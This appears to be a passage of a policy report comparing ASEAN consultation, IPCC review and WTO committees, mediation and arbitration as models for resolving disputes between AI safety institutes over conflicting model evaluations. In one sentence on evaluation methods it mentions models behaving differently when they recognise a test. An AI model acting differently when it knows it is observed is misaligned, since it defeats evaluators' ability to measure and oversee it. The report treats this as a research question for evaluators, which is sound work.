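The IPCC's rules provide for three rounds of review lasting at least six, eight and eight weeks, unless governments agree otherwise. That is 22 weeks, or about five months, not counting time for writing. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking, but Kimi K3 overtook it in July. A statement in June that GLM-5.2 was the best would have been out of date before the first round of IPCC review ended.

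Government control adds further delay. In late 2025 IPCC members could not agree on a timetable for their next reports, because some wanted them ready for a 2028 review of climate policy and others wanted longer to read the drafts. They had failed to settle this at earlier meetings, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported little optimism that they would agree. The IPCC decides by consensus, as ASEAN does, so a minority can delay the schedule as well as the text.

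The AI Safety Report is much faster. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and came out about two months later. Its writers still found this too slow. They had already finished the 2025 edition when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so Bengio had to add a note about the results. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first of two shorter updates. The second followed about six weeks later.

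The UN panel's findings can also go out of date within months. In July 2026 the panel gave 45 per cent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of 2,500 questions. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because Claude used tools, but a reader who relied on the July figure would have underestimated what models could do by November. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

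None of these reports could have helped with the disputes of 2026 as they happened. DeepSeek released V4 after the AI Safety Report came out, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after the UN panel's report.

Questions about evaluation methods stay relevant longer than questions about a particular model. Next year, evaluators will still need to know whether success at attacking a simulated network predicts success against a real company, how often models behave differently when they recognise a test, and how much a token budget changes a score. An annual assessment has time to collect evidence on these questions, and two institutes in a dispute could then start from its findings.

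## Consultation and consensus in ASEAN

Governments that can't agree on a joint test or wait for an assessment can still talk to each other. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has relied mainly on talk since its founding in 1967. At its summit in May, ASEAN (2026) reaffirmed that dialogue and consultation were "the primary means of addressing differences". Its longest technical dispute, over smoke from Indonesian fires, resembles a disagreement over AI findings because governments drew different conclusions from much the same satellite data.

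### How members reach consensus

ASEAN diplomats describe their method with two words from Malay and Indonesian, *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus). Writers on ASEAN usually trace both to village meetings in Java, where people talked until nobody objected.

ASEAN members do most of their negotiating before ministers meet. A government with a proposal, or the country that holds ASEAN's rotating chair, sounds out the others in private. If one of them objects strongly, the sponsor rewrites the proposal or drops it, so no government has to lose in public. Ministers don't vote. Rodolfo Severino, a former ASEAN secretary-general, explained that a proposal has consensus when enough members support it and no other member objects strongly enough to block it. If members cannot agree, they postpone the matter, sometimes indefinitely. The Philippines has claimed the Malaysian state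 of Sabah since the 1960s, and ASEAN has never resolved the claim.

Woon (2012), in *Dispute Settlement the ASEAN Way*, traced these habits to a wish to avoid losing face or making others lose it, a preference for consensus over confrontation, and a dislike of interference in a country's internal affairs. Woon, a Singaporean lawyer who helped negotiate ASEAN's Charter, pointed out that several founding members had recently been in conflict with each other, so their first aim was to build trust.

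The need for consensus gives every member a veto. In July 2012, ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in 45 years because Cambodia, the chair that year, would not accept references to particular incidents in the South China Sea between China and ASEAN members. But members occasionally act over an objection. In October 2021, they kept Myanmar's military ruler out of their summit despite his government's protest.

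### Formal bodies that members rarely use

ASEAN's *Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (1976) directs governments to settle disputes through "friendly negotiations". It also provides for a High Council of ministers to handle disputes that could disturb regional peace. The council can recommend mediation or an inquiry into the facts and, if the parties agree, conduct either itself. Under ASEAN's *Rules of Procedure of the High Council* (2001), each Southeast Asian party to the treaty has a seat. The council decides by consensus, and Woon noted that it cannot take up a case unless the disputing parties agree.

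The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) sets general rules for making decisions and settling disputes. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic principle for decisions. Article 22 requires members to try dialogue first, and Article 23 lets them ask the chair or the secretary-general to mediate. Under Article 24, disputes about an ASEAN agreement follow that agreement's own procedure, while disputes that concern no ASEAN agreement follow the 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation. Article 25 calls for further procedures, including arbitration, for disputes not otherwise covered.

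Under Articles 26 and 27 of the ASEAN Charter, unresolved disputes and refusals to comply go to the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of national leaders. The Summit also works by consensus and includes the leaders of the disputing countries, so a government can help block a decision against itself. Article 28 preserves members' right to take disputes elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

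The procedure for economic agreements is much stricter. Under the 2004 version that Woon described, a complaint goes to senior economic officials if consultations fail to resolve it within 60 days. The officials must set up a panel unless they all agree not to, and they count silence as consent to the panel, so a single government cannot stop the case. The loser can appeal, but must then comply or risk losing trade concessions.

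| Procedure | Can one party block it? | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| High Council under the 1976 treaty | Yes | None |
| Economic protocol of 2004, revised in 2019 | No | None by 2014, and no later case is publicly known |
| Arbitration under a 2010 protocol to the Charter | Yes, if the foreign ministers cannot agree to order it | None by 2014, and no later case is publicly known |
| Help from the ASEAN chair | Yes | Several attempts, including the Thai-Cambodian conflicts of 2008–2011 and 2025 |

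The entries up to 2014 come from *If You Build It They Still Will Not Come* (2014), which found that no member had invoked any of the three formal mechanisms. The Jakarta Post's *After 50 years ASEAN's peace treaty needs new teeth* (2026) confirms that the High Council had still not mediated a dispute by March 2026. Fulcrum, a commentary site run by a research institute in Singapore, attributes this to the difficulty of reaching consensus.

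That explanation can't account for the economic protocol, which works without the respondent's consent. In 2008 the Philippines could have brought a trade complaint against Thailand under the protocol, but it went to the World Trade Organization (WTO) instead and won. A senior ASEAN official told Woon that members lacked confidence in their own mechanism. No member wanted to be the first to try it, so it never built a record that might have reassured them.

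When members drafted the Charter, some delegations wanted a court, but the others quickly rejected the idea. Woon inferred that they did so because the rule of law was weak in some countries, and a judge who took orders from a government would have undermined the court. The arbitration protocol of 2010 was a compromise. If the respondent refuses arbitration, the foreign ministers can order it within 75 days, but only by consensus. Woon wrote that, as a means to a binding settlement, the protocol was "set up to fail". No member had ratified it when he wrote, but it later came into force, according to a Vietnamese government notice, Thu Vien Phap Luat's *Thong bao 51/2017/TB-LPQT* (2017).

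### Whose smoke?

In dry years, landowners and farmers in Indonesia burn forest and drained peatland to clear it, and the wind carries the smoke to Malaysia and Singapore. After a disastrous season in 1997, ASEAN members negotiated an agreement on transboundary haze, which they signed in 2002. It commits them to prevent and monitor fires. Article 27 requires them to settle disputes amicably by consultation or negotiation, which, Woon remarked, "hardly inspires confidence". Indonesia, the main source of the smoke, did not ratify the agreement until 2014.

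The members do share evidence. The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre, hosted by Singapore's weather service, has monitored fires and smoke in the region since 1993. Singapore isn't a neutral host, because it is one of the countries that complain about the haze. This matters less because much of the data comes from American satellites and other countries can download the same images.

The satellites detect *hotspots*, points in an infrared image that are much hotter than their surroundings. A hotspot covers an area several hundred metres to a kilometre across, so it may contain one fire or several. Clouds and thick smoke can hide a fire completely. Agencies use different satellites and confidence thresholds, so they can publish different counts for the same day. These are differences in test protocol, like those between CAISI and DeepSeek.

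In September 2019 the haze closed thousands of schools. Indonesia's environment minister, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, said some of the smoke in Malaysia came from Malaysia's own fires, including those in Sarawak, and accused its government of withholding information. Indonesia's weather agency had reported that its satellite images from early September showed no smoke crossing from Sumatra to the Malay Peninsula. Malaysia's environment minister, Yeo Bee Yin, replied on Facebook that Siti should not be in denial and should let the data speak for itself. She cited the regional centre's latest count of 474 hotspots in Indonesian Borneo, 387 in Sumatra and 7 in Malaysia.

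Those numbers are striking, but they don't measure smoke. The amount of smoke S that reaches a town is roughly

S = E₁T₁ + E₂T₂ + E₃T₃ + …,

where E is the smoke each fire gives off and T is the fraction of it that the wind carries to the town. A hotspot count leaves out T altogether and is a poor guide to E, because smouldering peat gives off a lot of smoke but relatively little heat. Suppose, to take an invented case, that all the fires are the same size but a town in Sarawak gets 100 times as much smoke from a nearby fire as from an average Indonesian one. The seven Malaysian fires would then contribute almost as much smoke there as the 861 Indonesian ones.

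Malaysia's case was much stronger for the country as a whole, since the seasonal winds blow from Indonesia and nearly all the fires were there. But Siti had a point about Sarawak, where peat fires near the town of Miri had polluted the air for weeks. A computer model of the wind could have estimated each country's share of the pollution at each monitoring station, but ASEAN had no procedure requiring the two governments to run one together and publish the result.

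The shared data settled where most of the fires were but not who was responsible for them. To determine responsibility, investigators need maps of which company holds which land. In 2013 ASEAN leaders approved a joint system for combining such maps with satellite images, but Indonesia and Malaysia were unwilling to make their maps public. During the 2019 fires, Indonesia sealed off land belonging to dozens of companies and said that some were subsidiaries of Malaysian groups. Some of the smoke over Malaysia may therefore have come from land that Malaysian companies controlled.

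Indonesia and David Gaveau, a French scientist working there, also disagreed about how much land had burned. Indonesia's official figure for most of 2019 was about 940,000 hectares, while Gaveau estimated 1.6 million for the first ten months. The research centre that had published his estimate withdrew it, saying it had not been peer reviewed, and in January 2020 Indonesia deported him for what officials called a visa violation. The government's final figure for the year was 1.65 million. Gaveau and his colleagues later used sharper images and raised their estimate to 3.1 million. Neighbouring governments had an interest in an accurate figure, but consultation gave them no way to protect Gaveau while he tried to measure it.

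Estimates of the harm differ even more. In 2016 researchers at Harvard and Columbia modelled how pollution raises the death rate in a whole population and estimated that the previous year's haze had caused about 100,000 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Indonesia had counted fewer than 30, including only deaths that authorities had linked directly to the haze. Officials in all three countries questioned the study. ASEAN did not arrange a joint review, which could at least have explained that the two figures measured different things.

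In October 2023, Malaysia again complained of smoke from Indonesia, and Siti again denied that any was crossing the border. The two governments had shared satellite images for four more years and still did not agree about them.

### Observers and landmines

On 16 and 23 July 2025, landmines injured eight Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border. Thailand accused Cambodia of having recently laid the mines, which it identified as PMN-2s, a Soviet design that it says its army has never stocked. Cambodia replied that the mines were left over from its civil war and that the patrols had strayed from agreed routes. Fighting broke out on 24 July and killed at least 48 people in five days.

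ASEAN had tried to help with a conflict on the same border before. In 2011, after clashes near the temple of Preah Vihear, Indonesia's foreign minister travelled between the two capitals as ASEAN chair. Thailand at first refused to accept Indonesian observers but gave in under pressure from the other members. The Thai army still resisted, and the observers had not arrived by the time Woon wrote, almost two years later.

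The attempt in 2025 got further. Malaysia, which held the chair, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia on 28 July. President Trump's threat to hold up trade deals with both countries also contributed. In August the two sides agreed to admit military attachés from other ASEAN countries as observers, led by Malaysia. One team worked in each country, staying on its host's side of the border.

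Observers at a blast site can confirm that a mine exploded, identify its type and look for others nearby. They can also estimate how long a mine has been in the ground from its casing and the soil and roots around it. Experts who studied images for Reuters thought at least some of the mines were probably new, but the images came from the Thai military. Knowing that a mine is new does not identify who laid it. The parties also disputed where the border ran, so they could agree on a mine's exact location and still disagree about whose territory it was in.

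On 10 November 2025 another mine injured Thai soldiers, and Thailand suspended a peace declaration that the two prime ministers had signed two weeks earlier. ASEAN observers inspected the site and, according to Thai officials, concluded that the mines there were newly laid. Cambodia continued to deny laying any. The observers reported to governments, not the public, so outsiders mostly had to rely on one party's account of the findings. Fighting resumed in December and killed about 100 people before a new ceasefire on 27 December.

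The observers probably narrowed the dispute, since Cambodia's claim that all the mines dated from the civil war became harder to believe, but they had no mandate to say who was at fault. The High Council could have opened an inquiry if both countries had agreed, but The Habibie Center, an Indonesian research institute, observed that no one invoked it over the conflict of 2008–2011 or that of 2025. Thailand also appealed to the members of the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. Unlike ASEAN's rules, that treaty allows members to send a fact-finding mission by majority vote if they cannot reach consensus.

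### Disputes that members take to court

ASEAN members sometimes accept binding rulings from outsiders. Indonesia and Malaysia asked the International Court of Justice to decide who owned the islands of Sipadan and Ligitan, and the court awarded them to Malaysia in 2002. Indonesia had first proposed taking the dispute to ASEAN's High Council, but Malaysia refused because it feared that the other members would favor Indonesia. Malaysia and Singapore took their dispute over the small island of Pedra Branca to the same court, which awarded it to Singapore in 2008.

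Woon noted that the governments in both cases were secure at home and could survive a defeat. Thailand's government was not, and its opponents used the dispute over the Preah Vihear temple against it. The court had awarded the temple to Cambodia in 1962, and in 2011 Cambodia asked the court to interpret that judgment, over Thailand's opposition. In June 2025 Cambodia announced that it would take disputes over other parts of the border to the court, but Thailand does not accept the court's jurisdiction. Yet in 2011, while the temple dispute was at its height, Thailand agreed to comply with a WTO ruling in a case it had lost to the Philippines. Few Thai voters cared about that case, which concerned taxes and customs duties on cigarettes.

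The most useful precedent for AI is a scientific dispute between Malaysia and Singapore. In 2003 Malaysia complained to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that Singapore's land reclamation was damaging the waters between them. In October the tribunal ordered the two countries to appoint a group of independent experts, agree on the group's terms of reference and have it study the effects within a year, instead of trying to decide the science itself. The experts reported in November 2004, and the following April the two governments signed a settlement based on the experts' work.

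Malaysia and Singapore could have commissioned such a study without a tribunal, but they did so only after the tribunal gave them a deadline and a reason to cooperate without presenting it as a concession. The tribunal could act because both countries had joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for binding procedures. AI has no such treaty, but two governments could still copy the tribunal's order by agreeing in advance to appoint joint experts whenever their findings conflict.

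### ASEAN's AI bodies

ASEAN's main guidance on AI is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, adopted in February 2024. Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, called it a "baseline standard" for the region. In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved a roadmap and an expanded guide that covers generative AI. The guide gives voluntary advice to organisations that develop or use AI, such as how to assess risks and how closely people should supervise a system. It has no procedure for cases where two governments' tests of the same model produce conflicting results.

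In October 2025 ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). It is separate from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, of which Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member. ASEAN AI SAFE is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Its functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national safeguards, but CADE's summary does not mention resolving disputes.

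Malaysia planned a permanent secretariat and a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026*. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that his ASEAN counterparts had endorsed the declaration, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

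The ASEAN Charter offers little help with disagreements over AI risk findings. If Singapore found that a model could help criminals break into banks and Malaysia found that it could not, the economic and arbitration protocols would not apply, because the dispute would not be about the meaning of an ASEAN agreement. Article 24 would send the dispute to the 1976 treaty, but conflicting test results would be unlikely to disturb regional peace, so the High Council would have little reason to take it up even if both countries wanted it to. They would be left with Article 22, which calls for members to resolve disputes through dialogue.

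Such a conflict is unlikely for now, because most ASEAN members don't test advanced models. Their more immediate problem is deciding what to believe when the United States and China publish rival findings. Phar and Li (2026) argued in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that a hotline between Washington and Beijing might manage crises between the two but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of frontier AI. ASEAN AI SAFE could help by having Singapore, which has led several joint tests, rerun a disputed evaluation with engineers from other members. An open-weight model would be enough for a first attempt. The declaration's provisions on shared research seem broad enough to allow such a rerun.

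Singapore also wants something stronger than regional consultation. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries needed common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

### Is the practice worth copying?

Defenders of the ASEAN way can point out that all the members keep taking part. They include democracies, communist states and a military regime, and few of them would have joined a body that could rule against them. Indonesia eventually ratified the haze agreement, and Thailand and Cambodia accepted observers in 2025. A government that has not lost face can also change its position more easily. Saving face is useful in technical disputes too, because an institute is more likely to look for an error in its own test if another institute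 mentions the problem privately before publishing anything.

It is harder to show that the practice keeps the peace. ASEAN's founding members have not fought a war against each other since 1967, but The Jakarta Post credits this mostly to their voluntary restraint and much less to the treaty's mechanisms. Consultation may work only for countries that are willing to restrain themselves. It did not stop Thailand and Cambodia from fighting twice in 2025.

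The drawbacks of consensus are clearer. Indonesia ratified the haze agreement twelve years after it was signed, while AI developers replace their models within months. A veto also favors whichever side benefits from delay. In a dispute about an AI model, that would usually be the developer, which can keep selling the model during the talks.

Silence about fault causes a further problem when the dispute is about facts. Two governments that agree to drop a quarrel over an island may both be better off, but if two safety institutes quietly drop a disagreement about whether a model can attack power stations, power station operators in every other country lose information they need. The regional centre in Singapore publishes its hotspot data every day and leaves governments to argue about blame. Safety institutes could likewise discuss motives and mistakes in private but publish their scores,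 their logs where that is safe, and the fact that they disagree.

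## WTO committees, mediation and voluntary arbitration

Governments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) question each other's technical evidence on the record. The committees on food safety and on product rules each meet three times a year, and any member can ask another to justify a rule that hurts its exports. A government that disliked the answer used to be able to sue and expect a final ruling. Since December 2019 it often cannot get one, because the WTO's appeal court has too few judges to hear cases. The committees have kept meeting, so their history offers some evidence of what technical questioning can do with and without the prospect of a final ruling.

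### Appeals into the void

A WTO dispute begins with consultation. If this fails, usually after 60 days, the complaining government can request a panel, normally of three people, to hear the case. The respondent can block the first request but not the second. In November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on new American import duties and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is practically automatic, because only the opposition of every member, including the winner, can prevent it.

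As a safeguard against bad reports, members could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges. But members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus, so the United States was able to block appointments from 2017 on. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the United States complained, among other things, that the judges had missed their 90-day deadline, given opinions on questions they did not need to answer and treated their own rulings as precedent. In December 2019 two judges' terms ended, leaving only one of the three needed to hear an appeal.

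A losing government can still file an appeal, and members may not adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over. Because nobody can hear the appeal, it stays open and the report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The online encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, reports 32 such appeals by April 2025. The United States has since filed at least one more, against a January 2026 ruling on subsidies in its Inflation Reduction Act (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*).

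The European Union campaigns against appealing panel reports when no appeal body can hear the case, but it may have done so itself. In a dispute with Indonesia, it said in February 2026 that it would explain its objections to the panel's report "when an appeal instance becomes available", according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). This suggests that it had filed such an appeal or intended to.

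On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start choosing new judges. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused. Members are also discussing wider reforms, and in October they held a session on alternatives to litigation and ways to make panel reports final. A 2026 Trade β Blog post describes the reform talks as "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement".

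### How a trade concern works

The committees deal with disagreements at an earlier stage. The SPS (sanitary and phytosanitary) committee covers food safety and animal and plant health. The TBT (technical barriers to trade) committee covers other product regulations and standards. Members must notify the WTO of many new rules while they are still drafts, so that other members can object before the rules take effect.

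A government that objects to another member's rule puts a *specific trade concern* on the committee's agenda. At the meeting, it explains the problem and asks for the reasoning behind the rule, and other governments may speak in support. The respondent answers, and the minutes record what everyone said. If the complainant is dissatisfied, it can raise the concern again at the next meeting. Nobody votes or rules on who is right. But the treaties require a member to explain, on request, a food rule that departs from international standards or a technical regulation that significantly affects trade.

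Governments settle many problems privately around the meetings. In 2021 South Korea resolved 11 export problems with six countries this way, according to Asia Business Daily's *Participation in WTO TBT Committee*. Chile, for example, agreed to revise a lower limit in its rules on washing machines' energy and water consumption after Korea pointed out that the limit hindered sales of highly efficient models. Chile presumably did not want to keep efficient machines out, so it could correct the rule without giving anything up. Korea could not settle 14 other complaints and raised them in the committee.

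Some concerns persist for decades. Members complained 53 times between June 2004 and March 2025 about import restrictions due to BSE, or mad cow disease (Food Safety News, *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade*, 2025).

### What "resolved" means

The WTO publishes figures on how many concerns governments have settled. The SPS and Goods Council figures come from WTO (2026) and *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (WTO, 2026). The TBT committee reports to the Goods Council. The TBT figures come from *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of concerns about digital trade.

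| Body | Concerns since 1995 | Reported resolved | Reported partly resolved | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPS committee, November 2026 | 640 | 326 | 75 | 63 per cent |
| Goods Council, October 2026 | 241 | 46 | 39 | 35 per cent |
| TBT committee, late 2025 | 886 | 12 | 13 | 3 per cent |

The 20-fold gap in recorded resolutions between the SPS and TBT committees almost certainly overstates how much better the SPS committee is at settling concerns. TBT members seldom report what became of a concern, so most have no recorded status. For SPS concerns, WTO staff write to governments about those the governments have stopped raising. In 2026 they contacted 39 members, and the 25 that replied reported 55 concerns as resolved and 19 as partly resolved.

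Those replies raised the total substantially. In late 2025, Lachmann counted 271 resolved SPS concerns, and adding 55 gives the 326 reported a year later. The combined share rose from 56 to 63 per cent over the same period. Much of this apparent progress may therefore have happened years earlier and gone unrecorded.

The reported share of resolved concerns also depends on whom the staff ask. In November 2025, replies to the Goods Council indicated that close to half of the concerns raised there were at least partly resolved. The council then decided to count only what the complaining governments reported, and the share in its next published figures was 35 per cent.

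A resolved concern doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent changed its rule, since the complainant may have accepted an explanation. When a complainant stops raising a concern, the outcome is even harder to interpret. The United States stopped raising one about European radio equipment after complaining that the EU had ignored its comments, which doesn't suggest a settlement. A concern about Indian telecoms rules had been dormant since 2021 when China revived it in 2025.

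Governments have brought 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement, compared with 886 concerns. The difference doesn't show how many disputes the committees prevented, because most of those concerns would probably never have become disputes anyway.

### China's questions about the EU AI Act

AI regulation has already come before the TBT committee. The European Union notified the committee of its draft AI Act in November 2021, listing consumer protection and human safety among the aims (Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). In March 2022, China raised eight points, including that the draft defined an AI system too broadly and that its penalties should change. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

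China raised the matter again at later meetings with a shorter list and stopped asking for a new definition. Lachmann doubts that this was progress. The definition in the final law is still broad, and the EU explained the draft in its replies but did not take up China's suggestions. Azevedo likewise found that the two sides touched on important questions but did not discuss the merits in depth or propose technical solutions. China did get official answers on the record about a law that its companies must obey in Europe.

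Other digital disputes have followed the same pattern. Lachmann identified 47 concerns about digital products in the TBT committee up to summer 2025, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States. By November 2025, critics had raised China's cybersecurity and encryption laws 26 and 27 times, respectively. When the committee discussed three Chinese cybersecurity measures in June 2018, the speakers mostly referred back to their statements from the previous meeting. Discussions seem to go better when less is at stake. For example, the United States thanked China for clarifying a rule on wireless chargers, although it still had some objections.

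None of these concerns was about a finding on its own, because the committees discuss rules. If CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 is dangerous, China has nothing to raise until the United States restricts the model. China could then ask for the evidence, and the United States might object that the TBT Agreement covers goods and not software, or that the restriction protects national security. India made the security argument in 2010 about its telecoms rules. The United States pointed out that the agreement names national security as a legitimate aim of product regulations, which implies that it covers such regulations. Governments now rarely dispute the committee's right to discuss digital rules, but they often disclose little on security matters.

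### Mediation

Governments that want more help than a committee provides can try mediation. Article 5 of the WTO's dispute rules covers mediation, conciliation, which is similar, and *good offices*, in which an outsider only helps the parties talk. Both parties must agree to the process, either can end it at any time, and what they say stays confidential. The director-general may offer to help without being asked.

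Members have rarely used Article 5 mediation. The best-known case, in 2002, followed similar procedures without formally invoking the article. Thailand and the Philippines objected to Europe's 24 per cent tariff on canned tuna because competitors in many former European colonies paid nothing. A WTO deputy director-general heard both sides and proposed that Europe admit 25,000 tonnes a year at 12 per cent. Europe did so in 2003.

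The mediator could settle on 12 per cent because it was halfway between 24 and zero, and both sides could accept half. A disagreement about facts is harder to settle this way. If one institute measures a success rate of 62 per cent and another measures 48, a mediator who proposed 55 would only be inventing a third result. The mediator could more usefully propose a joint test, wording that both institutes accept, or a way for one to see the other's logs.

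In 2014 the SPS committee adopted its own procedure, which lets a member ask another to join consultations with a facilitator, normally the committee's chair. The other member may refuse but should give its reasons. If it accepts, the two aim to finish within about six months, and nothing they say affects their legal rights. Members had spent years negotiating the procedure, yet by 2020 none had used it.

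One likely reason is that it adds little to what delegates can do in informal talks. A request also draws attention to the dispute, and a government that won't compromise in private has no more reason to do so with a facilitator. Lachmann has similar doubts about using mediation for politically sensitive digital rules. Mediation may work better when both governments want to settle and need a third party they can blame for the compromise.

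### Arbitration among volunteers

Article 25 of the dispute rules lets two members agree to arbitration. In its first 25 years, members used it only once, in 2001, when arbitrators calculated how much an American copyright exemption was costing European rights holders. After the Appellate Body stopped working, some members saw that Article 25 arbitration could replace it.

Nineteen WTO members announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in April 2020, according to *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. Each participant promises not to appeal into the void against another. After finishing its report, a panel suspends its work before the report reaches the full membership, so neither party can yet file an ordinary appeal. The losing party then has 20 days to request arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten review the legal questions, normally within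 90 days, and both parties must accept the award. Pauwelyn (2023) lists the arrangement's improvements on the old system in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*.

The MPIA had 34participants by March 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). They include Brazil, Britain, China, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The arrangement covers 61 WTO members if the EU's 27 countries are counted separately. The United States, India and Indonesia are not participants. When Viet Nam joined in 2025, the EU calculated that the participants accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*.

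The arrangement had produced two awards by the end of 2025. In December 2022 arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe. Aceris Law discusses the second award, from July 2025, which concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries. The panel had mostly sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed part of its decision and ruled for the EU. Turkey, which had not joined the arrangement, agreed to similar arbitration for a single case about medicines and also lost to the EU.

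Arbitrators have issued only two awards in more than five years, although governments may also have accepted panel reports because they knew that an appeal would be heard. The patent case is the more impressive of the two, because China was a major power with a mostly favorable report. It could not simply keep that result, because it had promised in 2020 to arbitrate, before it knew which cases it would win. Indonesia had made no such promise. When a panel ruled on its restrictions on raw materials, it declined the EU's repeated offers of arbitration and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. Two safety institutes that want an arbitrator should likewise choose one before either has a finding to defend.

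Some governments postpone the adoption of a ruling while they negotiate. In April 2023 a panel found for Taiwan in a dispute over India's tariffs on electronics. India and Taiwan then repeatedly asked the other WTO members to delay a decision on the report, most recently until 27 October 2026, according to Third World Network. China and Turkey have done the same with a report on electric vehicles. In both disputes, the parties know how an independent panel judged their case but have not yet had to comply or appeal.

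### When the scientists disagreed about beef

WTO panels have had to decide cases in which experts contradict each other. The longest of these disputes began in 1989, when Europe banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used six of these hormones, brought complaints in 1996. Under the SPS Agreement, a country may choose how much risk it will accept, but it must base its food rules, except provisional ones, on a scientific risk assessment.

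In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef because Europe's studies had not examined the specific danger of hormone residues in meat. One scientist advising the panel had estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that eating treated beef would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources", but it gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on any study of his own.

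Europe kept the ban even though, from 1999, the United States imposed extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year and Canada imposed smaller ones. Europe also paid for 17 studies and a new assessment, which concluded that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could damage DNA directly. If so, no dose would be entirely safe. A joint committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization believed that oestradiol caused cancer only through its hormonal effects, so small enough doses were harmless. It had set an acceptable daily intake of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

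Europe then argued that it had complied and that the duties should end. A new panel consulted six scientists. When the scientists disagreed, the panel sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found best supported. It decided that the new assessment did not justify the ban.

In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed that decision, finding that the panel had exceeded its role by in effect carrying out its own risk assessment. The panel should have asked whether Europe's assessment was supported by "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether it was correct. The judges said a panel should identify the science that the government relied on, which may be a minority view. It should then check that this science comes from a qualified source and meets the standards of its field, that the conclusions follow from the evidence, and that the results justify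 the measure. The judges also objected to two of the six experts because they had helped to prepare the international assessments that Europe was criticising.

The Appellate Body said that it could not determine from the record whether the ban was legal, and the parties never found out. In 2009 Europe and the United States agreed that Europe would let in more hormone-free beef and the United States would reduce its duties. Canada settled in 2011. The ban remained, and 12 years of litigation had not established whether the residues were dangerous.

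The standard has more force than this outcome suggests. In 2010 the Appellate Body applied it to Australia's restrictions on apples from New Zealand, which Australia justified by the risk of pests. For events that it called negligible, meaning that they "would almost certainly not occur", Australia's analysis used a probability anywhere between zero and one in a million, with every value equally likely. The average is one in two million. If such an event could happen to any of the roughly 150 million apples that Australia expected to import each year, the analysis would imply

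150,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 75

occurrences a year of something that would almost certainly not occur. A reviewer can point out this contradiction without knowing anything about apple pests. Australia lost, and New Zealand's apples were admitted the following year.

### Using the standard without a panel

Safety institutes could ask the same questions about each other's findings, since answering them doesn't require a judge. CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months would probably both pass, because each uses a recognisable method and reaches a conclusion that follows reasonably well from the tasks its author chose. A third government would learn that neither figure was baseless. A reviewer could also object, without calculating a better margin of error, that CAISI's leaves out the choice of weights.

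METR's review of Anthropic's risk report focused partly on finding weak steps in the company's reasoning, because that was easier than working out the true level of risk.

The standard would be less useful for deciding what to believe. The WTO's judges made it lenient because a country may legitimately be more cautious than its neighbours and needs only a respectable case for caution. An electricity company that wants to know whether a model can attack its network needs the best available estimate, but two institutes could both meet the standard while giving it opposite answers.

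"Respectable" also has a clearer meaning in toxicology, which has had decades to agree on test methods, than in AI evaluation, which has had joint guidance only since 2026. Reviewers might therefore dismiss an unfamiliar method that was better. Independent reviewers would be hard to find too. In 2008, the judges excluded people who had worked on the rival assessment. AI evaluation is a small field, so a similar rule could exclude many of the people who understand the tests.

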